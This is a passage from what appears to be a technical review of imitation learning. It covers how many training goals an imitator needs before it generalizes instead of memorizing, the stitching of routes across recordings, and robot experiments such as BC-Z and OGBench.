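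On the bandit, this student closely matched the formula that treats actions as interventions. On the three control tasks, it clearly outperformed ordinary cloning, matching DAgger on two and coming close on the third. But it needed exploration data and, on the bandit, more training. The researchers generated new demonstrations throughout training, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a small dataset.

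The separate network can learn only about hidden variables that affect how the environment responds. It could infer which engine a button controls from how the spacecraft moves, but not whether a demonstrator prefers food or water, because that preference shows only in the demonstrator's actions. A student has to treat those actions as evidence of the preference when it studies recordings, and stop treating its own actions as evidence when it acts for someone else.

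Vuorio and colleagues also prove that exploration is unnecessary if every recording is infinitely long and covers every action in every situation infinitely often. Each recording then shows both how its environment responds and what its demonstrator does, so a student can compare the responses it gets with those in the recordings and imitate the demonstrators whose environments match its own. This is a strong assumption, since real recordings are much less complete.

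Shao and colleagues work with a fixed set of ordinary recordings, but they mainly address noise that neither the demonstrator nor the student can see. They assume the noise is added to the action and its influence fades after a known number of steps. They can then use older parts of the history, which are unrelated to the current noise, to separate the demonstrator's intended action from the noise. Their target policy still infers the demonstrator's private information from a history that includes actions, so removing the noise does not by itself stop the student from treating its own actions as the demonstrator's.

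## How many different goals must the training data contain?

If the training data contains M goals, an imitator that predicts its training recordings as well as possible assigns zero probability to any other goal. The optimal predictor derived earlier is a weighted average over the goals in the data, and each goal's initial weight is its frequency in the data. A goal that no demonstrator pursued starts with a weight of zero. Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it, so that weight stays at zero whatever the imitator observes.

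More evidence doesn't help and can make the student more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose someone with a third destination walks the 100-tile corridor and is equally likely to use a left or right tile each time. By chance, the two counts typically differ by about eight. Each surplus tile multiplies the odds by four, so the student favors one of its two familiar destinations by about 65,000 to 1.

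To handle a new goal, a student therefore has to depart from the optimum of its training loss. Trained networks sometimes do this, and the clearest measurement of it comes from a problem that doesn't involve goals.

### Sixteen examples of a function

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to predict the outputs of linear functions. Each input x is a list of eight random numbers. The function multiplies them by eight fixed coefficients w and adds up the results, and the output includes some noise:

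y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise.

The network receives 16 pairs of x and y from one function and has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The function's coefficients correspond to a goal and the earlier pairs to the history. Adapting to the earlier pairs without changing the network's weights is called in-context learning. Before training, the researchers drew M sets of coefficients from a bell curve, and they trained the network only on those M functions. They then tested it on new functions with coefficients drawn from the same bell curve.

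Two formulas serve as yardsticks. The memorizing predictor assumes that the function is one of the M in training. It averages their coefficients,

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²).

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of stored function i on the pairs so far, and σ² is the noise variance, which is 0.25 in the main experiments. At that variance, if one stored function's total squared error is 3 higher than another's, it gets about 1/400 of the other's weight. The predictor that weights the stored functions this way has the lowest possible training loss.

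The generalizing predictor allows any coefficients and uses the bell curve as its prior. The result is a standard method called ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs so far, one per row, y contains their outputs and I is the identity matrix. No list of stored functions appears in the formula, so it works equally well on functions from training and on new ones.

By the bound given earlier, the memorizing predictor's total log loss is on average at most log₂ M bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the function, which is 6 bits for 64 functions and 14 bits for 16,384. The generalizing predictor's average excess is ½ log₂ det(I + XᵀX/σ²), or about 22 bits over the 16 examples. Knowing the list of M functions therefore lowers the average loss by at least 16 bits per sequence with 64 functions and at least 8 with 16,384. The network was trained on squared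 error rather than log loss, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that knowing the list helps less as the list grows and still helps at 16,384 functions.

### What the transformer did

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor, doing as well as possible on the training functions and poorly on new ones. With more functions, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression. It became much better than the memorizing predictor on new functions, but its training loss was above the attainable minimum.

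Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was merely undertrained by giving it more sequences from the same functions. If it was, more data should have moved it toward the memorizing predictor, whatever the number of functions. That happened only below a threshold between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) functions, where more data per function made the network worse on new functions. Above the threshold, more data brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the set of functions had not grown.

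The standard run had 128 million training sequences, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 functions, so the network had plenty of opportunity to learn each one. Another possibility is that it had stored all the functions, but imprecisely. The researchers tested this by replacing each stored function in the memorizing predictor with a small cloud of similar ones, sized to do best on new functions. The transformer still beat this predictor.

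They also tested functions halfway between two training functions. On these, a network trained on 32 functions did no better than the memorizing predictor. One trained on 1,024 functions did better, though not as well as ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression. Some ability to handle new functions therefore appears well before the threshold, but below the threshold further training weakens it.

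The threshold depends on the network, how it is trained, and the number of coefficients in each function. For a smaller transformer, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. Widening the larger network made no difference. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. Doubling the number of coefficients from 8 to 16 and again to 32 roughly doubled the threshold each time. That increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of functions needed to cover the space of possibilities, which is exponential in the number of coefficients.

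*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derives the behavior of a much simpler transformer in the limit of very many coefficients, and also finds a transition from memorizing to generalizing. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) places this transition at one training function per coefficient and finds that it persists when the training functions are unevenly spread. With eight coefficients, that rule would give a threshold of eight functions instead of more than 16,000. The simpler network probably stops memorizing with so few functions because it has few parameters in which to store them individually.

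### Why would a network accept a higher loss?

A network can switch from memorizing to generalizing before it runs out of room to memorize. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) gave a one-layer transformer 100 labeled items and then tested it on the label of one of them. The transformer could either memorize the label of every item in the training set or learn to look the item up in its input. Only the second method works for new items. The transformer switched to it when the training set reached about 10,000 items, although the part that memorizes had enough capacity for all of them.

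Nguyen and Reddy explain the switch as a race between memorizing items and learning to look them up. Both abilities develop at the same time in separate parts of the network, and whichever develops first removes most of the error that would have trained the other. Memorizing K items takes time proportional to about K^0.7, while learning to look items up takes the same time however many there are, so with enough items the network learns to look them up first. The theory also predicts that random starting weights determine which method the network learns in runs near the threshold. In about 250 such runs, the network typically learned to look items up early or not at all.

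Wurgaft and colleagues, whose transformers moved between the two kinds of predictor, give an account based on simplicity instead of speed. They treat training as if it weighed two hypotheses:

log odds of memorizing over generalizing = γ · n^(1−α) · ΔL − C.

Here n is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's training loss is, and C is a penalty for its extra complexity. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A list of functions gets longer with each one added, whereas the ridge formula stays the same length. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the lower loss and the network generalizes. As n grows, the lower loss counts for more and the network may switch to memorizing. A larger M delays the switch because it raises C and shrinks ΔL.

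The equation has three adjustable constants, α, β (which is part of C) and γ. With these fitted to some of the training runs, it closely predicted the transformers' outputs in three problems, including the linear functions, where it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. Wider networks behaved as if the penalty on complexity were smaller, so they memorized more, which is consistent with what Raventós and colleagues found for their small model.

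The two accounts conflict less than they may seem to. One describes which circuit forms first, and the other describes which kind of solution training tends to reach first and which it eventually prefers. They differ on capacity and on what happens in the long run.

### Two circuits and two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied the networks' internal workings in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. Their data are sequences of ten symbols in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, according to a table of probabilities. Each training sequence comes from one of K tables, and the table is the hidden variable.

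The generalizing circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the sequence and averages what came next. The memorizing circuit turns each pair of neighboring symbols into a list of numbers and averages these lists over the sequence. This average, called a task vector, identifies the table, and a later layer retrieves that table's probabilities from the network's weights. When the researchers replaced one sequence's task vector with another's, the network's predictions followed the other sequence's table.

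This result matters for anyone looking for a goal inside an imitator, because the network with the clean internal label for the hidden variable could tell known cases apart but could not handle new tables. The network that could handle new tables mostly read the statistics off the sequence and needed such a label less. However, a simplified version of the task-vector circuit also learned to generalize, provided that it trained on enough tables and its task vector was about long enough to hold a whole table.

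Gibson and colleagues found one threshold at about 94 tables. Below it, the network memorizes before the generalizing circuit can form. Two interventions supported the idea of a race between memorization and generalization. Slowing down the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the memorizing part the identity of the table in use raised it about tenfold. The second result suggests that attaching an identification number to each demonstration could make it easier for a student to memorize the known cases, reducing the pressure to infer anything from behavior. A description that also makes sense for new cases might have a different effect.

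The researchers estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 tables. Between the two thresholds, the network first learns to generalize, then switches to memorizing with more training. Above the second, it seems never to memorize, because it can't store and retrieve so many tables. In the simplified circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities cut this threshold by a factor of ten. So capacity affects whether generalization lasts rather than whether it appears.

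### Can the ability fade?

Under all these accounts, an imitator can handle new cases halfway through training and fail on them at the end, but the accounts differ on the conditions for this. Nguyen and Reddy saw the ability disappear only when they penalized large weights more heavily in the part of the model that looks items up than in the part that memorizes. In Wurgaft and colleagues' equation, the ability can fade without this imbalance, because the memorizing predictor's lower loss eventually outweighs its complexity.

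Raventós and colleagues reported that above their threshold, the network only gets closer to ridge regression with further training. The threshold did not move when they trained the small model for four times its usual length. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) found the same contrast in theory and simulation, with error on new functions rising during training when there were few training functions and falling steadily when there were many. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the general claim, because in one of their settings the network drifted slowly toward memorizing even with very many tasks. Under their own equation, though, the switch to memorizing can take practically forever once the two predictors give nearly the same outputs.

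Gibson and colleagues' second threshold would reconcile these findings, but they obtained it by extrapolation. The time before memorizing took over grew so steeply with the number of tables that a fitted curve became infinite near 7,000. A second estimate, from the share of tables the network had memorized, gave about 5,000. No finite experiment can show whether memorizing never takes over above the threshold or only does so after a very long time, but the difference hardly matters to someone training an imitator. The practical danger is below the threshold, where the training loss keeps improving while performance on new cases gets worse, which only a test on held-out cases would reveal.

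### Many similar goals

Even ten thousand training goals may not prepare an imitator for a new one if they are all from a limited range, such as destinations in the north of a city when the new one is in the south. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) measured this effect with linear functions. It treated each function's set of coefficients as a direction, trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a central one, and tested them on directions on the opposite side. The transformers succeeded once the training angle reached about 120 degrees, regardless of the number of coefficients. On a globe, the area within 120 degrees of a pole is three quarters of the surface.

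The range of the training functions therefore has its own threshold, and training on many functions doesn't make up for a narrow range. Raventós and colleagues drew their new functions from the same bell curve as the training functions, so their figures apply to new functions of the same kind.

### From functions to goals

The argument about the optimum holds for any hidden variable. Thresholds such as 64 or 16,384 don't carry over, for several reasons.

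Sixteen examples nearly determine a function with eight coefficients, and the same formula turns examples into predictions for any such function. A demonstrator's behavior is usually less informative. The first half of a walk across a room fits every destination further along the same line, and a few more steps in that direction rule out little. To predict the rest of the walk, the imitator needs some idea of what people might want in that part of the room. If the demonstrator is heading for a cupboard that nobody opened in the training data, the imitator also needs to know how to open cupboards, which it can't learn by inferring the goal.

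In the function problem, the network's last prediction also doesn't affect its next input, whereas a student's actions affect what it faces next, so it can drift away from the situations in the demonstrations.

It is also hard to count the goals in a dataset. Lynch and colleagues' play recordings contain 18 if one counts the test tasks, but about 750,000 if one counts every hindsight goal. Most hindsight goals differ only slightly from others, and the student received them as input, so even a very large count would not show that it had to infer them.

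The advice on how to collect data does seem to carry over. If an imitator trains on few goals, more recordings of the same goals can tie it more closely to those goals, while adding new goals has the opposite effect. Varying the layout of the room has a separate effect and does not replace varying the goals.

### Measurements on trajectories

No one seems to have measured how many different goals the training data must contain for an imitator to infer a demonstrator's goal from purposeful behavior. Two studies come close. One uses recordings of movement, and the other has a goal as its hidden variable.

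Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, trained networks to predict what an agent will see next in a maze from its earlier observations and its actions. The hidden variable is the maze. A network can recognize a maze from training or learn the layout of a new one as the agent moves through it. They kept the total number of images constant and varied the number of mazes and the length of the recordings. The table shows the accuracy of the predicted images after 10,000 steps in the maze, measured in decibels. Each increase of 3 decibels halves the squared error.

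| Training data | Mazes from training | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 128 mazes, long recordings | 26.0 | 21.5 |
| 32,000 mazes, long recordings | 25.1 | 24.7 |
| 128 mazes, short recordings | 21.8 | 19.6 |
| 32,000 mazes, short recordings | 20.5 | 20.3 |

The results for mazes resemble those for functions. Training on few mazes gave better predictions in those mazes but much worse ones in other mazes, while training on many nearly eliminated this difference. Variety was of limited use to a network trained on recordings of 100 steps rather than 10,000, because it had never had a long history to learn from.

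In a second test, the networks predicted the motion of a cart balancing a pole, with gravity, masses and pole length varying between environments. A network trained on only four environments did better on new ones early in training than at the end, so the fading also occurs with trajectories. Training on 8,000 environments from a narrow range of settings worked about as well as training on 16 from a wide range, and both did much worse than training on 8,000 from the wide range. However, these results concern predicting how an environment responds to actions, not inferring goals.

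In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) varied the number of goals in the training data. Their recordings show simple programs learning by trial and error to find a hidden target cell on a grid. A transformer learns to predict each program's next action from the earlier observations, actions and rewards, so this is behavioral cloning with a long history and no goal label. In the test, the transformer chooses its own actions and has to find a target that no training program had.

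On a grid with 80 possible targets, no version of the network learned to handle new targets after training on only 10. A harder task, in which the agent must find a key and then a door, has about 6,500 possible goals. A standard transformer trained on 100 of them did poorly on new ones, although earlier work had succeeded with the same method and 2,048 goals. Zisman and colleagues' modified transformer came close to the best possible performance after training on the same 100. It has a built-in layer that finds earlier points in the history that match the present one, much like the generalizing circuit that Gibson and colleagues describe. This result is consistent with the idea that memorizing and generalizing compete during training, since making generalizing easier to learn should then reduce the number of goals needed.

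The number of goals needed also depended on how carefully the researchers tuned the training. With 60 goals on the simpler grid and 1,000 recordings, the modified network reached its best performance after about 20 trials of different training settings, while the standard one needed more than 400. When a network fails with few goals, the failure may therefore be partly due to poor settings.

These students learn the goal from reward. Once a student reaches the target cell, it can tell from the reward that it should stay there, and it can return in the next episode. It never has to infer where a demonstrator is going from the demonstrator's movements. A rule such as "search until the reward appears, then remember the place" works for every cell on the grid, and a student can learn it without knowing why a demonstrator would prefer one cell to another.

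The usual test also counts a goal as new even if it is right next to a training goal. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) describes a version with 100 cells, using 80 as training goals and the other 20 as test goals. If the 20 are picked at random, a test cell away from the walls has about a 99.9% chance of having at least one training goal among its four neighbors. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports almost equal performance on training goals and new goals in this kind of room, which shows that students can handle new goals in small gaps between familiar ones on a grid they already know.

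## How well do imitators pursue goals they never saw?

A withheld cell on a small grid is new only in a weak sense when training cells surround it. Other tests require more generalization. The table lists five ways a goal can be new to a robot arm that learns from recordings of people moving things around a kitchen.

| What is new | What the recordings show | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|---|
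| A value between training values | People placing cups 10 and 30 cm from the wall | Place a cup 20 cm from the wall |
| A value beyond the training values | The same | Place a cup 50 cm from the wall |
| A pairing of a familiar start and a familiar goal | People carrying cups from the sink to the counter, and others from the counter to the shelf | Carry a cup from the sink to the shelf |
| A combination of familiar objects and actions | People pushing cups and lifting bowls | Push a bowl |
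| A kind of goal | People moving objects from place to place | Balance a spoon on the rim of a cup |

The rows are ordered roughly from less to more novel, but not strictly from easier to harder. For example, reaching a spot far outside the demonstrated range may be harder than pushing a bowl.

Several results from earlier sections belong near the top of this table or outside it. InfoGAIL's blended code produced a path between two demonstrated lanes. Play-LMP's operators had already done the same things as its 18 test tasks while playing, so those tasks were not new goals. CALVIN tests the same tasks in an unfamiliar room.

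In the tests below, the student either receives the new goal or tries codes until one fits. The tests therefore measure whether a student can pursue an unseen goal, not whether it can recognize one in someone else's behavior.

### Values between and beyond the demonstrated ones

In *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025) used three simulated tasks in which one hidden number varies between demonstrations, and they withheld parts of that number's range. The number is the running speed of the HalfCheetah robot (1 to 5 meters per second), the distance at which a car pulls out to overtake another (11 to 40 meters), or the spot on a line where a robot arm puts down an object (over a span of 64 cm).

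The researchers divided each range into five equal intervals and recorded five demonstrations per interval. To test values between those seen in training, they trained students on the first, third and fifth intervals and withheld the second and fourth. To test values outside the training range, they trained students on the second and fourth and withheld the first and fifth. Students had only 15 demonstrations in the first test and 10 in the second, with no labels for the speed, distance or spot.

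All the main students were versions of InfoGAIL with a code of two continuous numbers. After training, the researchers drew up to 50 random codes, ran the policy with each, and measured how close the best attempt came to the middle of a withheld interval. A student can score well as long as some code produces the withheld behavior, even if nobody knows which code produces which speed.

The table compares the errors of InfoGAIL and Guided Strategy Discovery (GSD), the method Sreeramdass and colleagues propose, with two calculated baselines. If a student's behaviors were scattered evenly over the whole range, the closest of 50 behaviors would miss by about 1% of the range on average. A student that never left the demonstrated intervals would miss by at least 10%.

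| | Speed (m/s) | Overtaking distance (m) | Placement (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even scatter over the whole range | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Nearest edge of the demonstrations | 0.50 | 3.7 | 8 |
| InfoGAIL, between | 0.06 | 1.28 | 2.2 |
| GSD, between | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| InfoGAIL, beyond | 0.70 | 3.94 | 6.8 |
| GSD, beyond | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.8 |

When the goal lay between demonstrated values, at least one of InfoGAIL's 50 attempts usually came close. With only 10 attempts, its nearest placement was 7.1 cm off, almost as far from the goal as the edge of the demonstrations. When the goal lay beyond the demonstrated values, InfoGAIL hardly left the training range.

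### How Guided Strategy Discovery works

InfoGAIL rewards the student when a second network can predict the code from the student's behavior, but this reward doesn't specify where the behavior should differ. Sreeramdass and colleagues show the problem in an open two-dimensional space where demonstrators travel from left to right and cross a middle line at different heights. When they gave this reward a large weight, the second network assigned many different codes to a small area near the start. The student's paths bunched together or strayed from the demonstrations in no clear pattern.

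An existing remedy is to require similar situations to have similar codes. This spread the paths out evenly, but in every direction, so they did not necessarily lead toward the goal.

GSD instead tries to confine the variation to places that matter for the task. It learns a relevance score f(s, a) between 0 and 1 by splitting the discriminator into two parts:

D(s, a, z) = σ(λ · [f(s, a) + g(s, a, z)] + b).

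Here D is the probability that an observation-action pair came from a demonstrator, z is the code, σ turns any number into a probability, and λ and b adjust the scale. Training penalizes the square of g, the part that depends on the code, so whatever can be expressed without the code tends to end up in f. The researchers expect f to be high where all the demonstrators go and across the whole region in which they differ, including the gaps between them.

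The score then limits how fast the guessed code can change from one step to the next. If μ is the guessing network's estimate of the code, d is the distance between two successive observation-action pairs, and c is a constant, the rule is

f(s, a) · ‖μ(s, a) − μ(s′, a′)‖ ≤ f(s, a) · c · d · f(s′, a′).

When the next step leads somewhere irrelevant, f(s′, a′) is near zero and the estimated code has to stay almost the same, so the student can't make its code easier to guess by going there. For example, the robot arm can earn the reward by putting the object down at a new point on the line, but gains little by holding it in an odd place. The factor f(s, a) on both sides weakens the rule where the current situation is irrelevant. Without this factor, an irrelevant region could get its own code, which would reward the student for visiting it.

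With 50 attempts, GSD's average error was 18.3% lower than the next best method's for values between the demonstrated ones and 24.6% lower for values beyond them. The competing methods were InfoGAIL and variants the researchers made by adding other constraints or parts of GSD. Driving contributed most to these averages because its error fell by about half in both tests. For running speeds between the demonstrated ones, one variant did slightly better than GSD, with an error of 0.049 against 0.052.

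GSD's results outside the demonstrated range varied by task. When the target running speed was outside that range, GSD's closest speed was about as far from the target as the closest demonstrated speed, so it had learned little about running faster or slower than the demonstrations. Sreeramdass and colleagues suggest that gaits at different speeds differ too much for GSD to extrapolate easily. In the placement task, GSD came within 1.8 cm of targets at least 8 cm outside the demonstrated range.

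### How much of this concerns goals?

Only the object's placement is clearly a goal. The cars all have the same goal of overtaking, whether they pull out at 11 meters or at 40, and running speed could be either a goal or a way of running. The study's evidence about unseen goals is therefore limited to one-dimensional changes in where an object ends up.

The researchers list the restriction to one hidden factor as a limitation, and warn that the method may struggle with several factors or with factors that only show over time. They also chose each method's settings by its error on the withheld intervals. This gives every method the same advantage, but it probably makes all the errors smaller than they would be on values not used to choose the settings.

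GSD also needs a simulator to practice in, for 5 to 15 million steps depending on the task. Behavioral cloning learns from the recordings alone. Of the several kinds tested, three did about as well as GSD on in-between distances in the driving task, but none matched it beyond the demonstrated distances or in the running and placement tasks. A few demonstrations may thus be enough for cloning to fill gaps in an easy task, while practice becomes more important outside the demonstrated range.

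In another test, an expert guided a real robot arm through five pushing and five lobbing table tennis strokes, and students practiced in simulation. GSD hit the ball successfully most often and produced the greatest variety of ball heights. But the researchers did not withhold any heights, so the test doesn't show whether GSD can reach a height it never saw.

### Why can't cloning join two recordings?

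Suppose two paths cross in a park. Some demonstrators walk from the south entrance through the crossing to the north gate, and others walk from the west entrance through the crossing to the east gate. An imitator starts at the south entrance and has to reach the east gate. The demonstrations cover every step of that route, but none includes both its start and its end.

The student here is a goal-conditioned cloner, like Play-GCBC, whose training goals are always later states of the same recording. Training never pairs the south entrance with the east gate, so the loss doesn't depend on what the student would do given that start and goal. The right action is to walk north to the crossing. The student will do this if it has learned that everyone at the south entrance walks north, but it will set off across the grass if it has learned that people whose goal is the east gate always walk east.

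Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) use a five-state version of this example in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*. They call the missing ability "stitching" and treat it as a kind of generalization in which the imitator has seen both the start and the goal before, but not paired together.

The researchers found both shortcuts in trained networks. In ten training runs on a small example, three students ignored the goal at the starting state and succeeded. The other seven ignored the state whenever they received the test goal, and failed. The researchers then changed the demonstrators so that the right action at the start depended on the goal. This removed the shortcut that had led to success, and all ten runs failed. In a larger example, all ten runs succeeded before a similar change and none did afterward.

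An imitator may pass a test of stitching only because a shortcut happened to be available. Ghugare and colleagues also found that most of the start and goal pairs in an older set of maze tests, on which cloning had done well, occurred together in the training data.

The gap has a precise form. Let h stand for everything the recordings leave out about a demonstrator, including the goal. Cloning without any goal input leads to the policy

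β(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) · β_h(a | s),

where β_h is the policy of demonstrators with hidden context h. This policy in effect picks a new demonstrator to follow at every step. In the park, if both groups are equally large, it turns east at the crossing half the time, even after coming from the south. Overall it visits each place as often as the demonstrators do, but it makes journeys that none of them made. Ghugare and colleagues measure stitching by comparing a student's success on pairs of places from these mixed journeys with its success on pairs from single recordings.

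Even infinitely many recordings from the same demonstrators would contain no walk from the south entrance to the east gate. In the maze experiments, ten times as much data improved a transformer's results only slightly, and adding layers had no effect. Inferring each demonstrator's destination perfectly would not be enough either, because the student would still have no example of what to do at the south entrance when the goal is the east gate.

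### Passing information between recordings

Many reinforcement learning methods can join the routes because they learn a value V(s, g) for each state and goal. For a goal that the student can reach in a predictable environment, the value can be defined as

V(s, g) = γ · V(s′, g),

where s′ is the best next state, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and the value at the goal itself is 1. The west-to-east recordings give the crossing a high value for reaching the east gate. The south-to-north recordings show that one can get from the south entrance to the crossing, so the south entrance gets a high value too. The calculation does not require both steps to come from the same recording.

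Ghugare and colleagues gave cloning some of this ability by changing the training examples. Suppose the state in an example is the south entrance, the action is to walk north and the goal is the crossing. A program finds a state near the crossing in another recording and replaces the goal with a later state from that recording. If it picks the west-to-east recording, the new goal is the east gate, and walking north is still the right action.

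Replacing goals in this way improved success by up to a factor of 2.5 across ten environments. For a simple feedforward network, it helped on five of six mazes with exact positions and on all four tasks with images. The method relies on a measure of which states are close together, which can wrongly count two points on opposite sides of a wall as close. The 2025 paper *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* warns that the new goal may be unreachable.

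### Stitching in larger mazes

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) included stitching in a standard benchmark, *OGBench*. Some of its maze datasets contain long journeys, while others contain only journeys of at most four cells, so a student may have to join up to eight of them to reach a test goal. The table shows success rates for the four-legged Ant robot. HIQL is a reinforcement learning method that learns values from the recordings and uses them to choose intermediate targets.

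| Maze | Recordings | Goal-conditioned cloning | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Long | 29% | 96% |
| Medium | Short | 45% | 94% |
| Large | Long | 24% | 91% |
| Large | Short | 3% | 67% |
| Giant | Long | 0% | 65% |
| Giant | Short | 0% | 2% |

In the large maze, cloning almost stopped working when the recordings were short, as the park example would predict. But it also did poorly there with long recordings, and in the medium maze it did better with short ones. So not every failure is a failure to stitch. Controlling a four-legged robot over a long distance is hard in itself, and the demonstrations were noisy. HIQL, which learns values, still dropped from 65% to 2% in the giant maze, so learning values doesn't guarantee success when a route requires many joins.

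OGBench includes a puzzle in which a robot arm presses buttons on a grid to produce a target pattern of colors. Each press changes the color of that button and its neighbors. The recordings show random presses, and the largest grid has nearly 17 million possible patterns, so the puzzle comes closer to a test of new combinations. Cloning succeeded in 2% of trials on the smallest grid and in none on the larger ones. GCIQL, the best value-based method on the smallest grid, succeeded in 95% of trials there but 12% on the largest.

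### Newer ways to stitch

One later approach, from *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025), changes how the student represents the goal. A student could reach the east gate if its network gave that gate and the crossing similar representations. It would then respond to the unfamiliar goal roughly as it does to the familiar one and walk north. The method trains the network to predict the representations of states some way ahead in the recording, which tends to give places along the same route similar representations. On average, it beat the other methods in the paper's comparison on OGBench, without learning values or planning a route.

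*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, TD-Aug, which also replaces goals but generates the replacements with a neural network. The network is trained to produce states that could follow a given state and action. Its training target is either the next recorded state or a state that the network itself generates from a later point in the recording. Its input does not identify the recording, so its predictions can pass from one recording to another where the recordings overlap. The cloning student then trains on a mixture of real and generated goals.

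On OGBench tasks that require stitching, TD-Aug raised the average success rate of cloning from 31% to 79% in navigation with exact positions, from 29% to 56% in navigation with images, and from 13% to 52% in manipulation. The student still learns its actions by imitation. The gains come from information about how states follow one another, which ordinary cloning does not use.

Two recordings that don't overlap may have no shared state where the student can cross from one to the other. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) generates short sequences of actions to bridge the gap, and trains a second network to predict whether each sequence would reach the other recording. It keeps the original recordings in the training data so that the student still learns the old routes along with the new ones.

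Value-based methods remain strong competitors. *MSPR* (2026) compared several methods on five stitching datasets, and HIQL, which is value-based, performed best on all five. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method that generates intermediate targets did best or nearly best in several mazes, while HIQL stayed ahead in others. The paper's likely explanation for HIQL's lead is that learned values can carry information about a goal across recordings.

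### Can robots follow instructions for new tasks?

An instruction can name a combination that no demonstrator performed. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) tested such instructions on real robots with 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks, which drew on nine skills such as picking up, placing, pushing and wiping. The researchers divided the objects into two sets and recorded 21 tasks with one set and 79 with the other. Most of the held-out tasks mixed the sets, as in placing a bottle from one set in a bowl from the other.

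The student received an instruction and a camera image. With four or five irrelevant objects on the table, it succeeded in 32% of trials on held-out tasks. The paper's headline figure of 44% leaves out tasks on which the robot never succeeded.

The student averaged about 48% success on the four held-out tasks that used objects from only one set, and 29% on the tasks that mixed the sets. New pairings of objects were harder, but the student could still do many of them. It placed grapes in a ceramic bowl in 70% of trials and picked up a pepper in 35%, but never managed to put a metal cup in a red bowl.

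The student also benefited from learning many tasks together. The researchers trained separate policies for the four tasks from a single set, with more than 300 demonstrations each, and all failed completely. The student did much better without having seen any demonstrations of those tasks, presumably because it had learned to find, grasp and release objects in the other tasks.

The robot usually moved toward the right objects, and most of its failures came in the last centimeter, such as not closing the gripper or letting go slightly to one side. So it seems to have used the instruction correctly more often than the success rate suggests. Its success rate with instructions was only 40% on 21 of the training tasks, so imprecise movement limited it on familiar tasks too.

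### What has changed since BC-Z?

Robot models have improved greatly since 2022, but their highest scores mostly come from familiar tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-0's near-perfect CALVIN score, for instance, is weak evidence of how well it handles new combinations of objects and actions.

Tests that change the goal have given worse results. The policies tested in LIBERO-Plus ignored an instruction that named a different object, which is a smaller change than many of those tested in BC-Z. Singh and Kanjilal's policy did better after training on rearranged scenes, but only the positions were new in that test.

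The training scenes may explain why the older robot could do what newer ones could not. Jang and colleagues put 6 to 15 objects on the table in random positions, so the image alone rarely revealed the task and the student had to use the instruction. In much of LIBERO, the scene does reveal the task, and being more capable gives a student no more reason to use the instruction.

### What does pretraining on images and text contribute?

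BC-Z turns each instruction into numbers with a network already trained on large amounts of text in several languages. Jang and colleagues left this network unchanged while they trained the robot. The network can give a new sentence about grapes and a ceramic bowl numbers close to those for sentences about similar objects and actions. The robot's ability to interpret a new goal therefore comes partly from the network's training text, and the demonstrations teach the robot how to carry out the goal.

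When the researchers replaced the instruction for each training task with an arbitrary identification number, the robot succeeded 42% of the time, about the same as with instructions. The language network therefore gave no advantage on tasks the robot already knew. It matters for new tasks, because a new sentence still carries information, whereas a new arbitrary number would be meaningless to the robot.

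The experiments do not show how much of the 32% is due to pretraining, because no student had a language network trained only on the robot's own instructions. A version that received videos of people instead of text succeeded in only 4% of trials on held-out tasks. It had to learn to interpret videos from 18,726 examples of the 100 training tasks, which are far less varied than the text used to pretrain the language network. The difference is consistent with a large benefit from pretraining, but videos are also harder to interpret than short commands. Even on training tasks, the video version succeeded in only 24% of trials.

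With newer models, it is even harder to say which tasks are unseen. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, for example, was trained on images and text as well as robot recordings, so a task missing from its robot demonstrations may still be described or pictured in its other training data. For such a model, a held-out task tests whether it can connect knowledge from text and images to movement, not whether demonstrations with different goals led it to infer a goal that none of them pursued.

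Separating these contributions would require training the same robot policy on the same demonstrations, with and without pretraining, and comparing the two versions on combinations missing from the demonstrations. The scenes would have to allow several tasks, as BC-Z's did, so that the task could not be inferred from the image.

### New kinds of goals

None of these experiments tests a truly new kind of goal. BC-Z's held-out tasks all used actions that the robot had practiced with other objects. Perhaps the strangest task was wiping the table with a banana, and the robot succeeded in 10% of trials.

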